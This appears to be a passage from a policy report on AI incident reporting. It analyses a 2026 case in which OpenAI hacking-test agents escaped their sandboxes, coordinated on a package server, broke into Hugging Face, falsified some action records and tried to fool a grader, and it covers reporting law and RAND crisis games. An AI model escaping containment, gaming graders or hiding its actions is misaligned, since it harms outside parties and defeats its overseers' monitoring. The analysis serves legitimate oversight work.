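Delays in reporting past incidents are a rough measure of how well such reporting works. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

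The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police took about as long to be disclosed. The model submitted it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police found out in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

OpenAI apparently took about two months to notice the Medicare breach and another month to report it. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip but reported it fairly quickly after that. Legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one has happened. A 72-hour deadline would therefore have saved nearly a month for the Medicare breach and perhaps a week for the false tip, but it would not have shortened the time each company took to notice what its agent had done. A government that wants earlier warning also has to ask how companies monitor their agents, and CNAS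 recommends that reporting rules cover monitoring systems.

Google's case looks more like reluctance to disclose. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The companies took a very different approach to a discovery about cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

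The government had time to act before the announcement. On 2 December, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December). Executive Order 14409 did not oblige the companies to come forward, although it mainly concerns hacking.

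They had good reasons to do so anyway, because the discovery showed how capable their models were, and announcing it without preparation could have put their own systems at risk along with everyone else's. A company has no such reasons to tell the police that its model invented a tip about a homicide. A voluntary system will probably work better for impressive discoveries than for embarrassing mistakes, and a staff watching for loss of control mostly needs to hear about the mistakes. The cryptography case also shows only that the government heard before the public did, not that it heard promptly.

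### Employees, victims and outside investigators

After the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI employee told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how models could escape the company's internal constraints. CNAS recounts both stories and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems. He thinks companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, so incidents contained within their own systems can stay hidden.

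These employees are the closest thing so far to the shop worker in Dahl's Fort Dix case, although they talked to reporters, whereas he called the police. A warning staff can't do much with an anonymous remark in a magazine until someone sees the logs behind it. Other employees have made a more general appeal. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) mentions a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. The statement shows that many insiders are worried, but it doesn't describe an incident that officials could investigate. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for Senate talks on a bipartisan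 safety bill.

Victims have a stronger reason to disclose attacks, and OpenAI seems to have learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face's public account. But victims may not be able to tell an AI agent from a human hacker, so GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. On 12 November, the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that supports such information sharing was about to expire, and CNAS had proposed widening it to cover misaligned AI.

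OpenAI also let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It wants to make independent investigation compulsory for serious incidents and near misses, and to specify which data developers must keep. Without a data-retention rule, a company might routinely delete the logs before investigators arrive.

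### Chinese developers and open models

Many Chinese companies publish papers and let anyone download their models, so CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But it needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's unreleased models.

A downloaded model shows only what the company chose to release. To learn how many restricted chips the company used to train it, or what stronger model its engineers now use, officials need export records, intercepted messages or a source inside the company. Intelligence agencies do this kind of work routinely, and their analysts can also use the older indicators, because a government or company planning a large training run has to buy chips and find electricity for them. They are much less likely to learn that a Chinese company's agent misbehaved in an internal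 test last week.

Open models create a reporting problem wherever they come from, because the developer can't see what people do with them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The first report of such a worm would probably come from a victim. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting on open models and widely used agents.

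### The case for and against a federal reporting law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain incidents and dangerous capabilities. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of November, still no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

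The bill's list of reportable behaviour is close to a list of warning indicators. It includes attempts to evade oversight, deceive operators, resist shutdown, get unauthorised access or copy a model's weights out of a company. Developers would also have to report serious dangers that they avoided only by luck. The commerce secretary would set the thresholds for coverage. The bill doesn't require that a model has been released, so it could cover internal models. Fines could reach $2 million for each day a violation continues.

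The bill's main weakness is an exemption for behaviour that appears solely in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour is "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment." This spares companies from reporting every contrived experiment. But evaluation awareness makes it hard to know whether behaviour in a test indicates behaviour in deployment, and the bill leaves the first judgment to the company that would have to file the report.

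One objection to any such law is that a candid report contains commercial secrets. Hoefer points out that it might also give a plaintiff's lawyer a dated account of what engineers knew. The bill largely addresses both concerns by exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests, keeping them out of court cases against the developer, and barring governments from using them to regulate that developer, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. But under these protections, an official who learns from a report that a company is careless may have to prove it from other evidence. GovAI suggests piloting such protections first, which seems wise.

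None of this would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the reports. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar worry that Executive Order 14409 may concentrate sensitive model details in federal systems. Short reports would reduce the risk if companies had to keep the technical evidence themselves and show it to investigators on request.

A flood of trivial reports is a more serious danger. METR found that leading models cheated in at least one in six of their successful results on its hardest tasks. If a company's agents successfully completed 60,000 comparable tasks a day, about 10,000 would involve cheating at that rate. If even a tenth of those counted as deceiving an operator or getting round a safeguard, the company would have to send the government 1,000 reports a day. Commerce could not read them all, and the one that mattered might get no response, as happened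 with the Phoenix memo in 2001.

The Office of Rep. Moran says the bill avoids unnecessary burdens on industry, and its text requires the secretary to minimise them. A sensible rule would require monthly totals of common faults and an individual report whenever an agent reached someone else's systems or tried to copy its own weights. The totals would be useful because a rate that doubled after a new model came out would be worth investigating. Reporting could help even if the underlying problem is fairly mundane. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, but still thinks Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system.

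The hardest objection to answer is that mandatory reporting could become a way to watch Americans. Commerce could share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and an account of what an AI agent did will often include what a customer asked it to do. The bill protects developers in some detail but has no specific rule about customers' messages. Congress could require companies to remove customers' identities before filing, except in cases of imminent danger. It could also require agencies to get a warrant before asking for the names.

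## Judging what an incident means and when to act

An official who receives a prompt and honest incident report still has to work out what the incident means, and often has to act before anyone knows. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best case to practise on because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR all published accounts of it, and the explanation changed more than once in the six weeks between the first and the last.

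### What happened, and who noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. For the test, it had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

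The isolation failed when about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared server that supplied software packages and turned it into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

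People had noticed parts of this well before the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | A team inside OpenAI | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp what the messages meant |
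| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Monitoring systems and incident responders | Took the server offline, fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Shut the agents out, then told the public on 16 July |
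| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Began stopping the tests and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

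Hugging Face worked out within days that AI agents were behind the intrusion, but it did not know whose they were. It considered that someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules, or might be using an open model that had none. Both explanations assumed that someone had ordered the attack, when in fact nobody had.

### Three explanations

Intelligence analysts have a method for questions like this called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. It counters people's tendency to settle on the explanation that seems most likely and then collect support for it. Analysts first list several explanations, then write down the evidence and ask how surprising each item would be if each explanation were true. As with Ramsey and Boerner's Soviet indicators, an item that every explanation predicts doesn't help them choose. They provisionally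 keep the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Three explanations of the July break-in seem worth comparing.

*General evasion* means that the agents tend to get around limits in many settings, even when they could finish the job honestly. If this is true, OpenAI should expect trouble from related models doing ordinary work, and other companies should check their own models.

*Score-seeking* means that the agents break rules that keep them from getting a passing grade. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it usually involves small shortcuts, such as looking up an answer. The remedy would be to change how companies train and grade models.

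*Faulty test* means OpenAI's test setup caused the trouble. OpenAI told agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, and left a path to the internet. If so, a better test would mostly solve the problem.

These explanations can overlap, because a leaky test gives a score-seeking agent more to exploit. The method works better if each explanation is a claim about the main cause.

### What the agents were looking for

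The first accounts supported the simplest version of the score-seeking explanation. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had broken in to get test solutions, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

METR reached a different view after reading the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks, so most agents didn't need to steal one. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so they could fool it.

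The difference is less sharp than it sounds. METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The tools judged that 97 wanted the grader or information about it, and that 89 also wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When made to pick one main motive, the tools chose the grader for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's findings, still named looking up solutions as a primary driver, but acknowledged that most of the agents already had the flag.

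The agents kept going for days after they had the answers, which suggests they wanted more than the answers, so locking the answers up would not be an adequate defence against a repeat. They also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR studied contained some falsified entries, all of them small tests.

The effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

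Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described the attack as an effort to cover up the cheating. That is right if it means hiding the cheating from an automated grader, but METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. The clearest signs were innocent-sounding labels on malicious files the agents sent to Hugging Face.

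### Which evidence separates the explanations

The entries in this table are judgments, and another analyst might change several of them.

| Evidence | General evasion | Score-seeking | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents left their sandboxes and broke into another company | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| No agent tried to alert a human | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
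| Agents on unrelated tasks got round limits in May | Expected | Expected | Surprising |
| Agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on | Expected | Expected | Rather surprising |
| Agents worked hard to fool the grader but seldom tried to fool people | Rather surprising | Expected | Possible |
| Agents gave up their own chance of passing in order to help others | Possible | Surprising | Possible |

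The break-in, which made the headlines, fits all three explanations. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." That remark is reassuring, but it also fits all three explanations, because none of them predicts vandalism.

The figure of 93 percent is much more useful. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. If the agents had discussed tasks at random, unsolved ones would have made up about 22 percent of the discussion. They made up 93 percent, which means each unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as each solved one. An agent with a general urge to escape would presumably have that urge on easy tasks too. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many of these agents were looking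 for a way to pass a test that had no honest solution.

The incidents in May count against the faulty-test explanation, though less than they seem to. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open the online files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein data file left a note on the package server asking whether anyone had it. Neither was taking a hacking test, so ExploitGym alone can't be to blame. But both were stuck on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, and both had access to the same package server. If "faulty test" covers OpenAI's whole research environment, the May incidents are hardly surprising.

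The agents also seem to have known that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it would be social engineering. This restraint is some evidence against a strong version of general evasion, but it rarely limited what the agents did.

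Score-seeking doesn't fully explain the last row of the table. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own run, because the results might help the others. Often they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and assumed they would fail anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to help. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. It also found that agents adopted goals from one another. The list should therefore include a fourth explanation, that the agents had learned to treat any group of agents as their team. This probably applies in addition to score-seeking.

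On this evidence, score-seeking comes out ahead. Still, general evasion isn't ruled out, partly because of how METR had to work.

OpenAI limited METR to events up to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. One, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would have helped most to distinguish general evasion from score-seeking. The scope also excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems that ended on 19 July.

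METR's sample had a similar gap. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came from those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. That rate doesn't establish a general disposition among the agents, because METR could not compare those that used the board with the rest. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only about 6 percent ever used it.

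The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search them. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the findings, objected that this method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming and cooperating. This is a good objection, because a dishonest model might report few attempts to deceive people even if general evasion were true. The reassuring result is therefore weak evidence against general evasion.

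OpenAI could learn more from an experiment. It could give the research model solvable tasks in the same leaky sandbox and see whether it still breaks out, then give it impossible tasks along with a way to report them as impossible. If the model escaped during solvable tasks, that would point to a general tendency to evade containment. If it reported an impossible task and stopped, much of the blame would shift to the test. METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for OpenAI's own researchers. That precaution was sensible, but it made the incident harder to explain.

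### Bayes' rule

A table of surprises shows which explanation each piece of evidence favors, but not how far an official should change her mind. She can calculate that with *Bayes' rule*. For each explanation, she multiplies how probable it seemed before the evidence came in by how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. She then scales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

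Suppose an official has read only OpenAI's July statement. Her *priors* are 10 percent for general evasion, 50 percent for score-seeking and 40 percent for a faulty test. She then learns about the May incidents. She thinks the chance of seeing incidents like these was 60 percent if general evasion is the right explanation, 50 percent if score-seeking is, and 10 percent if the fault lay in one test. The numbers are illustrative.

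| Explanation | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General evasion | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 17% |
| Score-seeking | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 71% |
| Faulty test | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 11% |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, which sums to just under 100 because of rounding. The evidence made the faulty-test explanation much less likely but did little to distinguish between the other two, because it was almost equally likely under both. General evasion rose from 10 to 17 percent mostly because the probability of a faulty test fell.

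Writing the numbers down also makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. A colleague might reply that the whole research environment was leaky, so the chance of seeing the May incidents under a faulty test should be 0.4 rather than 0.1. That changes the results to about 13, 53 and 34 percent. The two officials can now argue about that one number, and they know what sort of evidence would be relevant to it.

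### A common sign of a rare danger

Bayes' rule also explains why most of a good indicator's alarms can be false. Suppose a warning staff treats an agent falsifying the record of its own actions as a sign of a dangerous case, one in which the agent would go on to resist its operators. The sign appears in 90 percent of dangerous cases and only 10 percent of harmless ones, which would be excellent by the standards of warning intelligence. If 1 percent of all cases are dangerous, only about 8 percent of the cases that show the sign are dangerous.

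Out of 1,000 cases, 10 are dangerous, and 9 of those show the sign. The other 990 are harmless, but 99 of them show it too. The staff therefore sees the sign 108 times, but only 9 of those cases, or about 8 percent, are dangerous. People who ignore the *base rate*, the 1 percent of all cases that are dangerous, tend to assume that about 90 percent of the cases that show the sign are dangerous.

The sign is still useful because it has raised the probability of danger from 1 percent to 8. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not to justify waking the president. If the staff then checks for a second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first, and finds it, the probability rises to 45 percent.

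Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous cases among AI agents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's count of 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. The count doesn't show how many of those agents would have resisted correction. The base rate matters because if 10 percent of cases were dangerous instead of 1 percent, the same warning sign would be right half the time.

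The base rate also helps explain the decision on 27 June. OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert about network scanning to a test in which the company had told agents to hack, and they let the run continue. Scanning must be common in such tests, and nearly always harmless. The staff were probably right that this alert didn't mean a serious escape was coming, but that doesn't settle whether they should have let the run continue.

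### When to act before knowing

An official doesn't have to believe that something is probable before acting on it. A simple rule is to act if

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of acting.

Suppose the on-call staff had put the chance of a serious escape at 8 percent. Stopping the run would have cost $1 million in wasted computing and delay, a break-in at another company would have cost $50 million, and stopping would have averted half of that loss. The expected saving is 0.08 × $50 million × 0.5, or $2 million, which is twice the cost of stopping, so they should have stopped the run even though a serious escape was unlikely. These figures are invented too, but pausing a test usually costs much less than a break-in at another company.

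People easily forget to estimate how much of the loss an action would avert. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI took the package server offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face by 11 July. The fix averted very little of the loss because the staff had treated the problem as a faulty server, when the agents could look for another flaw. If stopping the run in June would have averted only a tenth of the loss, the expected saving falls to $400,000 and the pause isn't worth $1 million.

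The right explanation is therefore useful mainly because it shows which actions would work. Some actions make sense under all three explanations. Stronger sandboxes would limit the damage whether the agents are evasive, strongly driven to score well or just poorly contained. OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July without waiting for METR's findings, four days before it agreed the terms of the investigation. Retraining every related model would be much more expensive, so it makes sense to wait for better evidence first, if that evidence is likely to arrive in time.

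### Is a 5 percent chance enough?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply similar reasoning to loss of control as a whole, writing that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should compel decision makers to treat the risk as a national, human and economic security priority. They are surely right that officials needn't wait until a catastrophe is likely, but their sentence gives only the probability, which is one of the four quantities in the rule.

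Suppose a loss has a 5 percent probability and would be 100 times the cost of acting. Acting is then worthwhile only if it averts more than a fifth of the loss. An action that averts half the loss is worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent, while one that averts only a tenth requires a probability above 10 percent.

The strength of the claim depends on what "priority" means. It is a strong argument for research, monitoring and planning, but a much weaker one for drastic measures. A 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $50 billion. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million a year, the highest figure that think tanks have suggested, would cost an extra $90 million, which would be well spent if it averted even 0.2 percent of that expected loss. A year-long halt to AI development that cost $500 billion would not be worthwhile even if it worked perfectly,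 because it would cost ten times the expected loss.

The claim also lacks a time limit. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about half a percent a year. If a measure's cost recurs every year, it has to be weighed against that lower figure, which falls below even the 2 percent threshold. The larger CAISI budget is still easily justified, since it would need to avert a little under 2 percent of the loss.

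A defender of the claim can fairly reply that $1 trillion is far too low, because the worst case might kill a large part of humanity. That makes the case for action much stronger. But if the loss is large enough, the rule justifies almost any action with a tiny chance of helping, so people can use it to support opposite policies. Some will say that slowing down averts the catastrophe, and others that the safest course is to build advanced AI before a less careful rival does. The size of the loss can't settle their disagreement, which is about what share of the loss each policy would avert, or whether it would add to the danger, and nobody has good figures for either.

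### Where the numbers run out

Two informed people can start with very different priors. Suppose a second official, who has followed AI safety research for years, gives general evasion 40 percent, score-seeking 40 percent and a faulty test 20 percent. With the same evidence and likelihoods as in the earlier example, she ends up at about 52, 43 and 4 percent, while the first official ended up at 17 percent for general evasion. Bayes' rule cannot be used to determine whose priors were right. The two officials would converge with enough good evidence, but the evidence from the July break-in is not enough.

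The two officials may not need to agree on the probability. Suppose locking away the research model causes a loss of one unit and, if general evasion is true, averts 90 percent of a loss of 20 units. Locking it away is then worthwhile if the probability of general evasion is above about 6 percent. Both officials' estimates are above that threshold, so they should make the same decision. If the threshold for a measure that causes a larger loss is 30 percent, their disagreement matters, and an experiment to resolve it is worth running. It therefore helps to work out the threshold before arguing about the probability.

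Correlated evidence is harder to deal with, because the calculation doesn't reveal when observations have been wrongly treated as independent. Suppose an agent is twice as likely to join an attack under general evasion as under a faulty test. An analyst who sees ten agents join and treats them as independent observations will double the odds ten times, multiplying the odds of general evasion relative to a faulty test by 1,024. But nearly all of these agents ran on one model, faced similar tasks and were reading the same message board, so they are closer to one observation than to ten, let alone 700. The published accounts aren't independent either. OpenAI supplied METR's transcripts and drew on METR's work for its own report, so where the two accounts agree, they do so partly because they used the same evidence.

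Officials' informal probability estimates also drift as they get used to small incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on Substack, argues that little about the Hugging Face hack was new and asks why this one got people's attention. Earlier signs had not done so inside OpenAI. Some staff saw the message board in May and others in June, and each time the company went on with its tests. Researchers there told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. By July, an agent leaving notes for other agents may have seemed like one more quirk.

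An official can be right to grow calmer after a series of harmless incidents. If general evasion predicts that some incidents will turn out badly and none do, she should lower her estimate, but only if the incidents ended mildly for a reason that is likely to hold next time, such as a safeguard that worked or an agent that stopped when told to. The July attack gives her little reason to do so. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down but doesn't know what. Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until the following day.

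## Rehearsing a crisis with officials and writing response plans

An official can decide correctly that an AI agent has to be stopped and then find that nobody knows who has the authority to give the order. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise about a stolen Learjet exposed a similar gap. It took only a meeting to find the problem, but the participants left without a solution.

### RAND's "Day After" format

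RAND holds similar meetings about AI. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project. Participants had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, which comes to about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

Players don't have to prepare. RAND kept the format light so that it could repeat each scenario with many kinds of people. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe how a session works:

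1. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.
2. An expert briefs them on an AI crisis set in the near future. They ask questions, discuss what the crisis means, go through options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president.
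3. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they go through the same steps again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first decisions.
4. In some runs, the facilitator also asks what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. RAND calls this *backcasting*.
5. Note-takers record the questions on which the discussion turned, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that they wished someone had written. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all the runs.

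Smith and colleagues expect the United States to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. The exercises let officials do some of the thinking beforehand. Backcasting is probably the most useful part for a warning staff. If a player says someone should have listed the water plants that can run by hand, someone can start on that list the next morning.

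### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on the United States affects self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

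In the first turn, players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move assertively enough to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan while asking China for emergency help with its networks. A wrong guess would therefore punish the wrong country and could also alienate the partner the United States most needed.

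Players also looked for *no-regret* responses, their term for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

"No-regret" slightly overstates the case for some of these steps. Isolating a data centre also cuts off any hospital that relies on it, and Beijing might interpret a sudden effort to protect American military communications as preparation for war. The steps are useful no matter who attacked, but officials must still weigh the harm each could cause against the loss it would avert.

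In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running. But they didn't know which machines those were, whether the government could switch them off, or how to coordinate quickly with the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also lacked specialists who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model, trace its owner, and tell an accident from an attack. Many players noted that most people with these skills work for private companies.

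After learning about the rogue agents, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The groups also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, ways to deter other countries from exploiting the chaos, and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks too, so officials would need another way to communicate.

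Two groups discussed the role of the public, and players disagreed about it. Some wanted citizens to help, as in wartime civil defence, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others thought that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face later supported the RAND players' worry about attribution. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI recognised them as its own. If the agents had belonged to a company that wasn't looking, their origin might have stayed unknown for much longer. But it's hard to work out who is behind most cyberattacks, so predicting this problem didn't take much foresight.

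### Who was in the room

Only 17 of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former US officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Eleven of the 17 officials took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The first three runs had 6 officials among 39 participants, and the third had only one official, alongside nine junior and two senior analysts.

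Who took part matters little for findings that came up in all four runs, since the all-official group shared them, but it matters more for the others. For example, Smith and colleagues attribute the worry about compromised telephone networks to "one exercise" without identifying it, so a reader can't tell whether former cabinet-level officials or junior analysts raised it.

RAND also chose the participants, starting with people whose offices dealt with AI, then adding agencies that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest, and people recommended by invitees or by RAND's own AI experts. This is a sensible way to find informed participants, but they may well take AI more seriously than the colleagues who would join them in a real crisis. Several of the work's donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors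 have no influence over its findings.

### Other scenarios

The groups in the Robot Insurgency all ended up wanting to cooperate with China. RAND's other scenarios led to different answers.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game in which China's leadership decides to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has already reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Players who mostly feared falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's. Those who mostly feared for human safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

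Much of this disagreement was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. How much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so the meeting ran into the same problems as using "AGI arrives" as a warning target. Players also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to check it.

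In Cyber Surprise, another scenario, which RAND reported on in 2026, players favoured an aggressive response to a Chinese lead. This result and the players' willingness to cooperate with China in the Robot Insurgency are both weak evidence of how American officials would treat China over AI, because the scenarios themselves had largely cast China as a rival in the first case and a fellow victim in the second.

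*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these sets, ten runs about biology with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Players could be expected to favor these measures after two hours of a surprise pandemic, but they did rank them above other proposals, such as more intelligence work.

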